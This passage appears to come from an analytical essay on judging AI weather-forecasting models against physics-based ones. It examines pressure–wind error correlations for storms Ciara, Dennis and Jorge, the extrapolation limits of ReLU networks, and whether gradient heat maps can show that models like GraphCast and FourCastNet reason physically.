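*Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* (Afargan-Gerstman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in forecasts of Ciara, Dennis and Jorge, three storms that hit the United Kingdom in February 2020. The forecasts started eight days before each storm's peak. A forecast that makes a storm too shallow, with pressure too high, should usually make the winds too weak as well, so errors in pressure and wind should be negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.50 for the average of the European Centre's physical ensemble, −0.39 for Pangu-Weather and −0.23 for GraphCast. The researchers suggest that the AI models may not account for physical constraints.

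There is another possible reason for the weaker correlations, which is that the AI models predicted the pressure better. Let the wind error be $-b$ times the pressure error, plus an unrelated error. With $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_e$ for the typical sizes of the pressure error and the unrelated error, the correlation is

$$r = -\frac{b\,\sigma_p}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Smaller pressure errors make this weaker even if $b$, the physical link, stays the same. Averaged over the United Kingdom, the pressure errors were 5.94 hPa for the physical ensemble, 4.66 for Pangu-Weather and 3.23 for GraphCast. Starting from −0.50 and changing only $\sigma_p$ in these proportions gives −0.41 for Pangu-Weather and −0.30 for GraphCast, which accounts for most of the difference. (The correlations come from a smaller box around each storm's center, so this is only a rough estimate.)

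Three storms with ten days of forecasts each also provide only about 30 daily values per model, too few to rule out chance. A stronger correlation is also not always more realistic. The correlation between pressure and wind themselves, rather than between their errors, was −0.58 in the physical ensemble and −0.51 in GraphCast, but only −0.31 in the reanalysis.

### What a failed test proves

Physical models can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their formulas for clouds and convection contain constants that modelers tuned to past observations, and HRES slightly underestimated the most extreme heat and wind records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that a network that disagrees with a physical model is not necessarily wrong. But physical models have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions because their equations for air motion and the conservation of energy do not depend on the range of past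 weather.

A network can also represent a relationship correctly within its training data and extrapolate it badly. Suppose damage from wind grows as $y = x^2$, and a network learns this almost perfectly for $x$ between 0 and 1. A network with ReLU activations computes a function made of straight pieces, so beyond the data it might continue along its last slope of about 2. At $x = 2$ it would predict 3, but the right answer is 4. A gradient map for any input between 0 and 1 would be accurate and physically correct, but would not reveal the error. This may be why the convection networks with causally selected inputs did poorly over a warmer ocean, and why the two-box ocean networks missed a collapse.

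FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones shows that whatever the network learned from weaker storms was not enough to predict stronger ones, but it does not show that the network relies on spurious correlations for ordinary weather.

A model's success on these tests also does not validate a heat map of its predictions. Pangu-Weather responded realistically to a depression without wind, but an explanation method that drops negative contributions would still misrepresent the model. GraphCast forecasts well six hours ahead, yet its sensitivity to temperature lacked the upstream pattern that physics requires. SFNO's gradients agreed with a physical model's for the storm Xynthia, which more directly supports interpreting a heat map physically, but this comparison covers only one storm.

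Researchers could use the withheld-cyclone experiment to test heat maps and forecasts together. They could compute heat maps for the same moderate storm from the FourCastNet version trained with strong cyclones and the one trained without them. If the two maps looked alike, a forecaster could not have used them to tell which version would fail when the storm reached Category 5.
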